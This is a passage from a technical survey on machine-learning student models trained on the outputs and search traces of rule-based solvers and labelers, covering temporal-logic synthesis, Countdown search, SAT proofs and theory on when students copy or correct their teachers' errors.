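The problems on which Strix timed out were no larger than the training problems, yet accuracy fell from 84.2% to 33%. The student may have inherited part of Strix's coverage gap because it never trained on problems this hard, or it may have failed simply because the problems are hard. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train one student on problems that Strix solves within two seconds and another on problems it solves within 120, then compare them on problems that take Strix between two and 120 seconds. None of these studies ran this comparison.

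The 2021 model also solved more problems when it had more attempts. Of the problems that Strix had not finished, it solved 12.6% with one candidate circuit and 31.1% with 16, where a problem counted as solved if at least one candidate was correct.

Cosler and colleagues describe the SYNTCOMP problems as outside the training distribution because their generator didn't produce them, but the patterns in the training data came from those problems. Schmitt and colleagues ran a cleaner test, using smart-home specifications that had not supplied any patterns. Their model solved 47.6% of the specifications within its size limits, compared with 67.6% of the SYNTCOMP problems within the same limits. It solved 11.1% of the full smart-home set. That set was small, and the percentages suggest that only 21 of its specifications were within the limits.

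### Pairing the student with a solver

NeuroSynt runs the student and an ordinary solver side by side. A program called a model checker tests whether each of the student's circuits meets its specification on every possible input and rejects those that don't.

| Solver | SYNTCOMP problems solved alone | Solved with the student |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 374 | |
| BoSy, an older solver, 120 seconds | 347 | 499 |
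| Strix, one hour | 858 | 889 |
| All the ordinary solvers combined | 945 | 965 |

Strix left 217 problems unsolved after an hour. The student solved 31 of these and failed on the other 186 (86%). It also failed on 515 problems that Strix had solved. Used without the solver, the student would therefore be a clear case of amplification, although many of the problems were larger than any it had trained on.

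More time also helps, as we would expect when the blind spot comes from a time limit. On the same computers, Strix solved 821 problems in 120 seconds and 858 in an hour. That gain of 37 is slightly more than the student's 31, but the student is much quicker, averaging 8.6 seconds per problem with a GPU, including the check.

The 20 problems that only the student solved are mostly similar. Cosler and colleagues describe 19 of them, and all 19 have specifications that are impossible to meet because they require two grants at the same step. Nearly all are large versions of the same arbiter, a circuit that shares a resource between processes. The student seems to have learned one useful skill, recognizing this contradiction at sizes where the solvers' searches became too long.

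A user needs the model checker to tell the student's correct circuits from its wrong ones. Unlike an ordinary solver, which gives no answer when it runs out of time, the student can give a wrong answer. Checking a circuit is far easier in theory than building one, and in NeuroSynt it took 0.35 seconds on average.

Checking an answer isn't always so quick. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) gave the solver ltlsynt 433 specifications that a circuit can meet, and it produced circuits for 396. Their model checker confirmed 354 of these but failed to finish within ten minutes on the other 42. It also timed out on 41 circuits written by GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. A student model's answers to the hardest problems may therefore be impossible to confirm in practice, even when they are right.

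### Problems with no solution

A single trace that satisfies a formula proves it satisfiable, but proving a formula unsatisfiable requires ruling out every trace. Hahn and colleagues left unsatisfiable formulas out of their training data, and their model always tries to write a trace. A checker would reject any trace it wrote for an unsatisfiable formula, but a user couldn't tell from the rejection whether the formula had no solution or the model had failed to find one.

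Other models do answer "unsatisfiable", but often without evidence. The model in *Learning to Check LTL Satisfiability and to Generate Traces* (2024) gives a trace only when it answers "satisfiable". NeuroSAT, from *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (2018), works on propositional logic, which has no time steps. It predicts "unsatisfiable" with low confidence until it finds a solution.

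Some solvers identify an unsatisfiable core, a part of the formula that is contradictory on its own. The checker used in *LTLGuard* (2026) does this for LTL. But Ghanem, Schmitt and colleagues note in *Learning Better Representations From Less Data For Propositional Satisfiability* (2024) that verifying a predicted core can be as hard as solving the original problem.

They trained a model to write full proofs instead, using a rule called resolution. From "x or y" and "not x or y", the rule derives "y", since y must be true whether x is true or false. If the formula also contains "not y", one more step gives a contradiction and completes the proof. The model picks two statements to combine and a program derives the result, so every step is valid.

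Ghanem and colleagues trained a model on a solver's proofs for 8,000 unsatisfiable formulas and its solutions for 8,000 satisfiable ones. On new formulas with 40 variables, the model found proofs for 99.6% of the unsatisfiable ones and solutions for 96.8% of the satisfiable ones. It could use up to four times as many steps as the solver's proof. They acknowledge that the model cannot compete with industrial solvers on its own.

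The solver's proofs were correct but often longer than necessary. A model trained only to imitate these proofs found shorter versions of about 18% of them. The team then replaced a training proof with the model's whenever the model's was shorter, which eventually cut the total number of steps in the training proofs by 32%. On new formulas, the model's proofs were still 15% longer than the solver's on average. They became 43% shorter when the model took its three best steps at a time and a program removed the unnecessary ones.

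Reactive synthesis has the advantage that even a specification no circuit can meet has a checkable answer. There is always a strategy for choosing inputs that forces any circuit to break such a specification, and the strategy can itself be written as a circuit, so a model checker can test it. Strix produced these strategies for the training data, and half of the 2021 dataset consisted of impossible specifications. With these answers to learn from, impossible specifications were no obstacle for Schmitt and colleagues' model. With 16 candidates, it was right on 86.7% of them and 70.7% of the possible ones.

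### General reasoning models

By 2026, researchers were also testing general language models on these problems without first training them on a solver's answers. Işık and Li gave GPT-5.2 four worked examples in its prompt. It gave correct traces for 86.8% of the LTL formulas, compared with 98.2% for their own small, specialized student model. In propositional logic, GPT-5.2 solved 99.7% of the problems and their model solved 98.0%.

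Results on synthesis changed quickly. GPT-5 solved 229 of the 433 specifications in Egolf and colleagues' test, far fewer than ltlsynt. GPT-5 had one attempt at each, with a medium reasoning setting and no feedback. Two months later, *Natural Synthesis* (2026) reported results for GPT-5.5 on all 1,586 problems from the 2025 competition, including impossible ones. The researchers used the highest reasoning setting and asked for circuits in Verilog, a standard hardware design language. When a circuit failed, the model checker returned an example of the failure and GPT-5.5 tried again.

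| Solver | Problems solved, out of 1,586 |
|---|---|
| ltlsynt, the competition winner | 1,297 |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning turned off | 123 |
| GPT-5.5, first attempt | 1,392 |
| GPT-5.5, after two rounds of feedback | 1,467 |

GPT-5.5 handled both kinds of problem, and 752 of its 1,392 first-attempt successes were on impossible specifications. Its lead shows that another method can solve many of the problems that ltlsynt and Strix leave unfinished. It doesn't measure whether models inherit those solvers' blind spots, because nobody had trained GPT-5.5 specifically to imitate them. GPT-5.5 may also have trained on some of the competition problems, which are public, although the researchers removed names and comments from the specifications.

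In the same study, the researchers also asked for circuits that would work for any number of clients. No program can verify this property in every case, so they could test each circuit only at particular sizes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, passed these tests on about 38 of 57 problems, but some of the circuits that passed could still fail at larger sizes.

Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop (2026), in *SemML 2.0*, instead use machine learning to guide a solver's search, while the solver still constructs the answer. Bad guidance can slow the search, but it shouldn't produce a wrong circuit. They report that their tool solves significantly more competition problems than Strix, ltlsynt or its own earlier version. *Natural Synthesis* compared GPT-5.5 with that earlier version, so GPT-5.5's lead over the best current solver may be smaller than the one in the table.

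## Models trained on the search traces of heuristic solvers

The models in the previous section trained only on solvers' answers. A solver can also record its whole search, including failed attempts, and a model can train on this record, called a trace. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tried this with solvers for a number game. The model first imitated the solvers and then trained on its own successful searches, so we can see what each stage achieved.

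The model performed slightly worse than the solvers when it was trained to imitate them. Training on successful searches raised performance to about the solvers' level in the original study and well above it in later studies, though the solvers were weak by design.

### A search written out as text

In Countdown, the player adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides a few numbers to reach a target. Most of these studies use four numbers, and the player must use each one exactly once. Moon, Park and Song (2024), in *Guided Stream of Search*, show a solver looking for a way to make 25 from 56, 58, 15 and 8. In shortened form, the search looks like this:

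```
58 − 56 = 2         left: 15, 8, 2
    8 × 2 = 16      left: 15, 16
        15 + 16 = 31    not 25
        16 − 15 = 1     not 25
    15 × 2 = 30     left: 8, 30
        30 − 8 = 22     not 25
        8 + 30 = 38     not 25
    15 + 8 = 23     left: 2, 23
        2 + 23 = 25     solved
```

This is depth-first search, which follows one option as far as it goes, then backs up and tries another. The student trains on the whole text, including the four dead ends. Breadth-first search instead explores all the positions it has kept at one step before moving to the next.

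Both kinds of search use a heuristic, a rule of thumb for how promising a position is. The sum heuristic adds up the remaining numbers n₁, …, nₖ and measures their distance from the target T:

h = |T − (n₁ + … + nₖ)|

The multiply heuristic uses the factors of T instead of T itself. Depth-first search skips any position where h is greater than T. Breadth-first search keeps only the best positions at each expansion, up to a limit set between one and five. Depth-first search and the five versions of breadth-first search, each run with either heuristic, give 12 solvers.

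The shortcuts create blind spots. One way to make 26 from 84, 2, 14 and 15 is to add 14 and 15, double the sum and subtract the result from 84. After the first step, the remaining numbers are 84, 2 and 29. Their sum, 115, is 89 away from the target, so depth-first search with the sum heuristic skips this position and never finds the solution. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) also found in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* that depth-first search sometimes discards the correct path early and gives up.

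The shortcuts keep the traces short enough for the student model, but the game doesn't require them. Four numbers allow only 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 sequences of operations, so a program could try them all. A solver's score also depends on how long it may search. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that depth-first search solved 49% of problems when allowed to backtrack 32 times and 60% when allowed 64.

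### What imitation achieved

Gandhi and colleagues generated 500,000 search traces, of which 285,501 (57.1%) reached the target. Lample and Charton had dropped the integrals that SymPy couldn't solve, but Gandhi and colleagues kept the failures, so their model trained on more than 200,000 failed searches on solvable problems.

The student was a language model with 250 million parameters, trained from scratch. The team also trained an identical model on a correct solution to each of the 500,000 problems, with no dead ends. On new problems, the student trained on search traces solved 51.3%, while the model trained on correct solutions solved 25.7%.

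The student still fell short of the solvers' 57%, probably in part because it made about two arithmetic errors per search, while the solvers calculate exactly.

The comparison with the solution-trained model also depends on how many attempts each model gets. The trace-trained model explored about 75 positions in a typical successful search, while the solution-trained model had only one attempt. When Qin and colleagues gave both kinds of model the same amount of computation, the solution-trained model could make many attempts, and it did better than the trace-trained model on Countdown but worse on Sudoku. Moon and colleagues found a bug in the original code that made some supposedly correct solutions wrong when a number appeared twice in a problem.

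To measure how closely the student resembled each solver, Gandhi and colleagues counted the positions both visited and divided by the number in the longer search. The overlap ranged from 0.27 for one of the breadth-first solvers to 0.57 for depth-first search with the sum heuristic. They conclude that the student didn't rely mainly on any one solver. However, a student that perfectly imitated a mixture of 12 solvers wouldn't closely match any one of them either, so these overlaps are little evidence that it searched in its own way.

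Qin and colleagues ran a clearer test by training models on traces from depth-first search alone. The models tended to make more mistakes where the solver had made more, and they solved a similar set of problems to the solver. Increasing model size from 3 million to 144 million parameters improved scores on Sudoku, where the solver succeeded on about 98% of problems, but not on Countdown, where the solver succeeded on 57%. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference to the traces, which set an upper limit on performance that the Countdown models had nearly reached.

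### Training on the student's own successes

Gandhi and colleagues then tried two ways to improve the student. In the first, called STaR, the student attempts the training problems again, a program keeps the searches that reach the target, and the original student trains on those. They repeated this three times. The second, APA, is a form of reinforcement learning that rewards searches for being correct and short.

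| Model | Targets used in training | New targets | Arithmetic errors per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 51.3% | 49.0% | 2.2 |
| Imitation, then STaR | 55.6% | 53.3% | 1.9 |
| Imitation, then APA | 56.5% | 54.2% | 0.7 |

Every test problem used a new set of numbers. Neither method raised the student's score above the solvers' 57%. Some of the gain from APA may come from better arithmetic rather than better searching, because arithmetic errors fell by about 70%.

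The paper's best-known result is that the improved students solved about 36% of "previously unsolved problems". These were 10,000 training problems whose traces in the dataset had failed. Each trace came from only one of the 12 solvers, so another solver might have solved the problem. The 36% is therefore not a success rate on problems that the student itself had failed before, or on problems that none of the solvers could solve.

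The team also tested the improved students on 10,000 problems that none of the 12 solvers could solve. The students solved about 4% of them, a real but small gain in coverage. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) confuses the two problem sets when it describes the 36% as a share of "previously unsolvable problems".

### Adding steps from the correct solution

STaR can only use problems that the student solves. Moon and colleagues got around this by inserting steps from a known solution into the student's failed searches.

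In one example, the student must make 26 from 84, 2, 14 and 15. It tries 84 ÷ 14 and 84 ÷ 2 as first steps and fails. A program replaces 84 ÷ 2 with the correct first step, 14 + 15, and deletes everything after the student begins to explore 84 ÷ 2. The student continues from there, and if it fails again, the program inserts the next correct step. The successful searches become training data.

A simpler method is to put the correct steps at the start, without any dead ends. The student solved 73% of the training problems when given one correct step and 92% when given two. But the resulting text was unlike what the student would normally write, and the team worried that training on it could damage the student's ability to search. Keeping some of the dead ends made the text closer to the student's usual output.

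They fine-tuned the student on these guided searches and then applied PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. They also used a different network of the same size and corrected the original code, which may be why their imitation-only student scored higher than the original student.

| Model | Targets used in training | New targets |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 57.5% | 53.4% |
| Imitation, then PPO | 65.1% | 65.9% |
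| Imitation, then PPO with a bonus for correct steps | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Imitation, guided searches, then PPO | 74.8% | 73.3% |

The guided student did best, but it had help from correct solutions that the heuristic solvers often couldn't find. The 65% is a better measure of how far a student can outperform its tools using only a check on its final answers. Using STaR before PPO made no difference to the final score.

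The original student model could probably have outperformed the solvers too. With the original network and data, Moon and colleagues reached 60.2%, compared with 56.5% for APA. Their version of PPO estimated the chance of success once per line of the search instead of once per token, which made it easier to identify the early steps that had helped.

Qin and colleagues confirmed the result with their much smaller student, which had 17 million parameters. After learning to imitate depth-first search, it solved 51% of the test problems. Reinforcement learning on the same training problems raised this to nearly 70%, compared with the solver's 57%. With only 200 test problems, the margin of error is about six points, half the student's lead over the solver.

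### Traces as a starting point for larger models

In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained larger, pretrained models on depth-first traces and then used reinforcement learning. They controlled how many dead ends each trace contained. The table shows accuracy on Countdown with four to six numbers after both stages.

| Model | No dead ends | One | Two | Three |
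|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.9% | 69.7% | 60.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 59.4% | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 37.6% | 63.0% | 48.2% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3.5-2B (2026) | 35.2% | 47.6% | 32.1% | 29.3% |

One dead end per trace worked best for all four models. On Sudoku, a harder search, five or ten worked best, and reinforcement learning without any traces failed completely. These results show that the traces still affected performance after reinforcement learning. The experiment doesn't test whether the models overcame a solver's blind spots, because every trace ended in a solution.

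Models can also learn to search from traces written by another language model. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) applied the same reinforcement learning to two pretrained models without solver traces. Qwen2.5-3B reached about 60% on Countdown and Llama 3.2-3B about 30%. Qwen already tended to check its work and backtrack, which Llama rarely did. Llama caught up after training on examples of this behavior written by another language model, even when all the examples ended in wrong answers.

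Cai and colleagues also found that training first on wrong answers could help. But when they shuffled the traces so that each problem was paired with a trace from a different one, reinforcement learning barely worked. The student seems to need examples of how to search for a solution to the given problem, and it can learn from them even if the search fails.

### What remains of the solvers' habits

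Reinforcement learning made the students less like the solvers but did not erase what they had learned. In the original study, the improved students visited more of the positions favored by the multiply heuristic, and the APA student's searches overlapped less with the solvers' overall. Qin and colleagues' student also became less like depth-first search in which problems it solved and how many mistakes it made along the way.

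None of this shows whether a particular blind spot disappeared. Researchers could test that by collecting problems that can be solved only by passing through a position the sum heuristic skips, such as 84, 2 and 29 in the earlier example. If the student's accuracy rose as much on these problems as on others, reinforcement learning would have removed the blind spot. The closest evidence is the 4% result, which suggests that most of the solvers' shared failures remained, at least with the original study's weaker training methods.

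Reinforcement learning can also narrow what a model tries. Qin and colleagues found that it raised the first-attempt accuracy of their solution-trained model to about 42%, but the gain came mostly from problems the model could already solve within 64 attempts. After this training, extra attempts helped much less because the model's answers had become too similar. *Boundary Fragility in Chunked Robot Manipulation and Post-Training* (2026) reports the same narrowing on Countdown with Qwen2.5-3B. Training the model on four different solutions to each problem before reinforcement learning largely prevented this.

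### Whether the gain needs a checker

All the methods that helped a student surpass its solvers used a program to check whether the student's searches reached the target. This is easy in Countdown, where the program only has to do the arithmetic. None of the studies retrained the student on its own unchecked searches as a control, so we don't know how much of the gain depends on the check.

A trained model may not need an outside checker. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.2-1B on correct solutions and on examples of wrong steps followed by a signal to backtrack. The model then generated many candidates and chose the one to which it assigned the highest probability. It solved 73.5% of problems this way, compared with 28.6% for the same model trained only on correct solutions. However, the training solutions came from an exhaustive search, so the process still included an exact tool.

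When the checker is unreliable, giving it more answers to choose from can lower accuracy. In the same study, a separate neural model chose one of several answers, and accuracy fell from 41% with 8 answers to 26% with 32. The researchers think the larger set gave the model more chances to pick a wrong answer that it rated highly.

Even an exact checker is little help if the model almost never succeeds. Patel (2026), in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model on puzzles in which symbols stand for unknown digits. A search program solved 71% of the puzzles. Patel tried eleven ways of writing out the search, as well as reinforcement learning and training on the model's own successes, but the model never solved more than 7%. It succeeded so rarely that there was almost nothing to reward. Its arithmetic was nearly always right, but it often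 rejected an option that its own calculation had just shown to be correct.

On another puzzle, finding a rule that transforms eight binary digits, the model started at 53%. Two rounds of training on its own verified solutions raised that to 68%, whereas training on search traces that Patel wrote for it left it at about 5%.

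## Why students copy some errors and correct others

Students in the earlier cases corrected some of their tools' errors and copied others, sometimes within the same experiment. Much of this happens because a student that treats several inputs alike can give them only one answer, and its training loss is lowest when that answer is the one the tool gave most often. The student therefore tends to correct a wrong label when correct labels outnumber it among those inputs, and to copy it otherwise.

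Lang and colleagues used a version of this idea to derive bounds on a student's error and tested them on movie reviews. Most of the other experiments in this section used neural teachers, so their results apply to rule-based tools only by analogy.

### Neighborhoods and expansion

The tool in the movie review experiment applies the earlier rules about "incredible" and "horrible" and labels a review by whichever word appears more often. Lang and colleagues split the covered set S by correct label and analyze each part separately. The tool's error rate α in one part, such as the covered reviews that are actually positive, is the share it labeled wrongly. The theory assumes that α is below one half.

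Every input x has a neighborhood N(x) of similar inputs, such as its paraphrases if x is text. A student is robust at x if it gives the same answer to x and every input in N(x).

Expansion measures how closely the correctly labeled inputs are connected to the wrongly labeled ones. The data has (c, q)-expansion if, whenever a set contains a share p > q of the correctly labeled inputs, its neighbors include more than a share c × p of the wrongly labeled ones. For example, if c is 0.8 and a set contains 90% of the correctly labeled reviews, its neighbors must include more than 72% of the wrongly labeled ones. The condition has to hold only for sets on which some student of the chosen type would be both right and robust.

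### How many wrong labels a student must correct

Suppose the student is right on a share u of the inputs that the tool labeled correctly, and on a share v of those that it labeled wrongly. The inheritance rate is then 1 − v. Let err(f, y) be the share of inputs on which the student f differs from the correct answer y, and err(f, t) the share on which it differs from the tool t. With two possible labels,

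err(f, y) = (1 − α)(1 − u) + α(1 − v)

err(f, t) = (1 − α)(1 − u) + αv

Subtracting one from the other gives

err(f, y) = err(f, t) + α(1 − 2v)

Expansion puts a lower limit on v. A robust student gives the neighbors of U the same answer as U itself, so if it is right on a share u of the correctly labeled inputs, it must also be right on at least cu of the wrongly labeled ones. The theorem applies only if the student fits the tool's labels well enough to make u at least 3/4. That means v is at least 3c/4, which leads to the bound for pseudolabel correction:

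err(f, y | S) ≤ err(f, t | S) + α(1 − 3c/2) + [2α/(1 − 2α)] × P(not robust | S)

The last term allows for inputs on which the student isn't robust. P(not robust | S) is their share of S.

Lang and colleagues measured these quantities for the movie reviews:

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's error rate, α | 11% | 33% |
| Measured expansion, c | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Student's disagreement with the tool | 12% | 29% |
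| Bound on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's actual error | 4% | 35% |

For a robust student, the formula gives an error bound of 0.12 + 0.11 × (1 − 1.5 × 0.848) = 0.09 for negative reviews. This is below the tool's error rate of 0.11, and a tighter version of the theorem lowers it to the 5% in the table. For positive reviews, the bound is above the tool's error rate, so it doesn't guarantee an overall improvement, and the student did slightly worse than the tool.

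We can also use the equations to estimate the inheritance rates. The student corrected about 86% of the tool's wrong labels on negative reviews and about 41% on positive reviews, so the inheritance rates were about 14% and about 59%. Of the reviews that the tool had labeled correctly, the student mislabeled about 3% of the negative ones and about 23% of the positive ones. These estimates are rough because the published errors are the worst of five training runs.

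The bound is useful only when it is lower than α. It doesn't guarantee improvement if the wrongly labeled inputs have too few correctly labeled neighbors, or if the student fits the tool's labels poorly or labels neighboring inputs differently. In these cases, the theorem doesn't rule out the student copying the tool's errors, but the student may still correct them.

The type of student also affects which errors it copies. A student that only counts words could rely only on "incredible" and "horrible" and reproduce the tool exactly, including its errors. The student in this experiment instead received a summary of each review from SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that gives similar representations to sentences with similar meanings. This made it harder for the student to separate a wrongly labeled review from its correctly labeled paraphrases.

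The experiment covers only one pair of keyword rules. Checking expansion exactly would take too much computation, so the team estimated it by training many students and taking the lowest value they found.

### Inputs that the tool leaves unlabeled

The bound for coverage expansion uses the same reasoning. If a robust student were wrong on many uncovered inputs, it would also be wrong on their covered neighbors, and there it would often disagree with the tool. For the set T of uncovered inputs with a given correct label,

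err(f, y | T) ≤ max(q, [err(f, t | S) − cα] / [c(1 − 2α)]) + [1 + α/(1 − 2α)] × P(not robust | T)

Here c measures how well the uncovered inputs connect to the covered ones. The theorem requires connections to both the correctly and the wrongly labeled inputs. It also requires err(f, t | S) + P(not robust | T) to be less than c(1 − q − α).

Suppose a robust student disagrees with the tool on 12% of covered inputs, α is 10% and q is close to zero. If c is 1, the student is wrong on at most 2.5% of the uncovered inputs. If c is 0.5, the limit rises to 17.5%. If c is 0.1, the theorem no longer applies, and the formula gives a meaningless limit of 137.5%.

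For unlabeled movie reviews, the bounds on the student's error rate were 37% for negative reviews and 33% for positive ones. Its actual error rates were 16% and 29%, much better than guessing.

The bound is never lower than q, so it doesn't rule out errors on small, isolated groups of uncovered inputs, even when the student does well overall. In temporal logic, the student solved most of the formulas on which Spot had timed out. This fits the bound, because those formulas combined patterns from the student's training data.

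### A misspelled diagnosis and a missing phrase

Whether a student that reads reports corrects or copies a labeler's error can depend on whether it treats the mislabeled reports like the correctly labeled ones. Suppose 990 training reports contain the word "cardiomegaly", which the labeler marks as positive, and another 10 misspell it as "cariomegaly", which the labeler leaves blank. If the student treats the two spellings alike, it will answer "positive" for all 1,000 reports because 99% of them are labeled positive, and so it will correct the 10 errors.

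Now suppose another 300 reports say "heart is mildly enlarged", which is missing from the labeler's list, so all 300 have a blank label. The student can easily recognize the phrase, and answering "blank" lowers its training loss without affecting its answers on other reports. It will probably copy all 300 errors. T-auto's results fit both predictions, since it corrected the misspelling and copied the error on the missing phrase.

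Both phrases mean the same thing as "cardiomegaly", so a doctor would treat all three alike. But training gives the student hundreds of examples that consistently label the missing phrase differently from the word on the list. Similar meaning prevents an error only if the student still treats the inputs alike after training.

The same labels could have a different effect on an image model, which has no access to the wording. About 76% of the 1,300 X-rays have a positive label, so if they all look alike to the model, it would predict positive for all of them and correct both kinds of error. The majority label can also be wrong, which would explain why one of the CheXpert image models ranked X-rays for enlarged cardiomediastinum almost in reverse.

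### Random errors and errors with a pattern

Random errors are easier to correct than a rule's errors. If someone flips 30% of the labels at random, most labels in almost any large group of inputs are still right. A rule that is wrong on 30% of inputs can be wrong on every input in some groups and right on all the others.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained large language models on labels from smaller ones. The students usually outperformed their teachers, but their rate of agreement with the teachers was often higher than the teachers' accuracy, which means the students had copied some errors.

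In a simpler experiment on science questions, the team controlled the type of error. The teachers and students were simple classifiers that used features from a language model.

- When a teacher used a subset of the student's features, the student could reproduce its errors exactly. It improved very little on the teacher.
- When the team replaced those errors with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels.
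- When the team added random errors to a teacher's labels, the student recovered roughly the teacher's original accuracy. It averaged out the random errors but kept the teacher's own.

Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned language models on labels with the same error rate but different patterns of error. When the errors were on the longest questions, the students learned to reproduce them much faster than they learned a real teacher's errors. With random errors, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

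In the most extreme test, the team added the teacher's verdict to every question, so the student could imitate the teacher by copying it. They measured the result as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the same student model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, so the students were barely more accurate than their teachers.

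Errors made by hand-written rules probably resemble the errors on the longest questions more than they resemble random noise, because a missing phrase or an ignored word is a simple pattern that the student can detect in the input.

The study also found that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors. The researchers suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the mistakes of other pretrained models. A keyword rule is easy to fit, so larger students may not copy fewer errors from a rule-based tool.

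### Reducing imitation

When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the teacher's errors. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that point requires correct labels. Llama's accuracy also rose and then fell when researchers trained it on labels from the rule-based NegBio. The theoretical study *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises against training for too long on a weak teacher's labels.

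Burns and colleagues reduced imitation by adding a term to the training loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher. With the smallest teacher and largest student, this raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped much less when the question included the teacher's verdict, with average PGR reaching only 4.6%.

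Later work by Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, shows that the expected misfit, or disagreement, between student and teacher characterizes the difference in their expected losses. In their analysis, a student is more likely to beat its teacher when it closely approximates the teacher's average prediction. Disagreement alone isn't enough, because it can also come from new mistakes by the student.

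Systematic bias in the data remains a problem. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies cases where both the teacher and the unlabeled data contain misleading associations, such as a link between the label and a demographic group. It proposes retraining the student on the examples the student is most confident about. *Trust Functions* (2026) frames the problem as identifying which of the teacher's labels are correct. It notes that students trained on weak labels still perform worse than those trained on correct ones, and cites earlier evidence that confidently wrong labels are especially harmful when the test data differs from the training data. Most rule-based tools give no confidence score, so their wrong labels look as certain as their right ones.

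### What happens when silence counts as a negative

Labeling silence as clean, as Habib and Pradel did with Error Prone, can turn a coverage gap into a wrong label.

Suppose a student can't tell 1,000 methods apart, and 800 of them contain a bug. A tool reports 400 of the bugs, confirms that 100 methods are clean and gives no answer on the other 500. Of those 500, 400 have a bug. The builder can drop the unanswered methods or label them clean:

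| Treatment of silence | Training examples | Labeled buggy | Student's estimated chance of a bug | Student's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 500 | 400 | 80% | Buggy |
| Label as clean | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | Clean |

Dropping the unanswered methods gives the student the right estimate, so it flags all 1,000 methods, catching all 800 bugs and raising 200 false alarms. Labeling the unanswered methods clean amplifies the tool's errors, because the student then misses all 800 bugs, including the 400 that the tool reported.

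If a share π of the methods in a group have a bug and the tool reports a share r of those bugs, labeling every unflagged method as clean lowers the student's estimate of the bug rate from π to rπ. The miss rate of over 95% cited earlier means r is below 0.05, so even if every method in the group had a bug, fewer than 5% would be labeled "buggy".

If r is known, dividing the student's estimate by r corrects it. In the example, 40% divided by 0.5 is 80%. But estimating r requires reference labels, and the correction fails if the tool misses a larger share of bugs in some groups than in others.

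The builder of a training set can't always leave out the code that the tool didn't flag. Many bug detectors report problems but never confirm that code is clean, so if the builder drops every method without a warning, only positive examples remain. The student can then minimize its loss by flagging everything.

### Actions that the teacher never takes

A demonstration shows which action the teacher took, and a student can learn from it only if the teacher's actions include the one it needs. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You LEAP*, state this as a mathematical result. It concerns the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities p are from the teacher's probabilities t:

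KL(t ‖ p) = Σ t(a) log [t(a) / p(a)]

The sum runs over all possible actions a. Ordinary supervised training on a tool's outputs minimizes this quantity, with t equal to 1 for the tool's answer and 0 for every other answer.

For a group of inputs that the student can't distinguish, the best p(a) is the average of t(a) over the group. This is why the student's best estimates in the previous examples matched the share of each label. If the teacher never takes an action on any input in the group, the average is zero, so the optimal student gives that action zero probability. Reweighting the training examples doesn't change this, because a weighted average of zeros is still zero.

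Dai and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple choice. The correct answer is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The teacher knows which it is and answers at once. The student doesn't know, but it can look before answering, for a small penalty. A correct answer earns 1. If the penalty is 0.1, a student that looks earns 0.9, and one that guesses earns an average of 0.5. The teacher never needs to look, so a student that imitates it perfectly will always guess.

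The experiments used a learned teacher, a copy of the student that received an enlarged view of the relevant part of an image. The student received the full image and a zoom tool. Before training, the model used the tool on every question. Four published models trained by imitation used it on only 7.1% to 58.7% of questions. An optimal student would stop using the tool entirely, but these models still used it sometimes because real training stops short of the optimum. A student also rewarded for zooming in on the right region kept using the tool on 87% of questions.

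The rule-based tool Error Prone can read code outside a method without requesting it, so the warnings used to train the networks included no examples of such requests.

The result applies to each step of a solution, so a student can still combine familiar steps in a new way, as the model trained on SymPy's individual steps did.

### What pretraining adds

A pretrained student already treats many related inputs alike, which should help it correct its teacher's errors. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows in a simplified mathematical model that a student can learn the easy features of a task from its teacher and rely on pretraining for harder ones that the teacher can't represent.

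Experiments with rule-based teachers show smaller benefits than this might suggest. *Ontology-driven weak supervision for clinical entity classification in electronic health records* (Fries, Steinberg and colleagues, 2021) trained BioBERT, a language model pretrained on biomedical text, on labels produced by combining lists of medical terms with hand-written rules. It scored both the combined rules and the student against expert labels. The last column gives the PGR calculated from their F1 scores.

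| Task | Combined rules | BioBERT trained on the rules' labels | BioBERT trained on expert labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 89.2 | 91.1 | 92.4 | 59% |
| Diseases | 79.8 | 79.9 | 84.5 | 2% |
| Disorders | 75.0 | 76.3 | 79.6 | 28% |
| Drugs | 85.8 | 88.3 | 93.2 | 34% |
| Negation | 93.0 | 92.7 | 96.1 | −10% |
| Timing of events | 69.2 | 72.9 | 86.2 | 22% |

The student recovered less than 35% of the gap on five of the six tasks. It did slightly worse than the rules at recognizing negation, and its gain on diseases was not statistically significant. The expert-trained model had the same pretraining, so the difference between the two BioBERT models comes from their labels.

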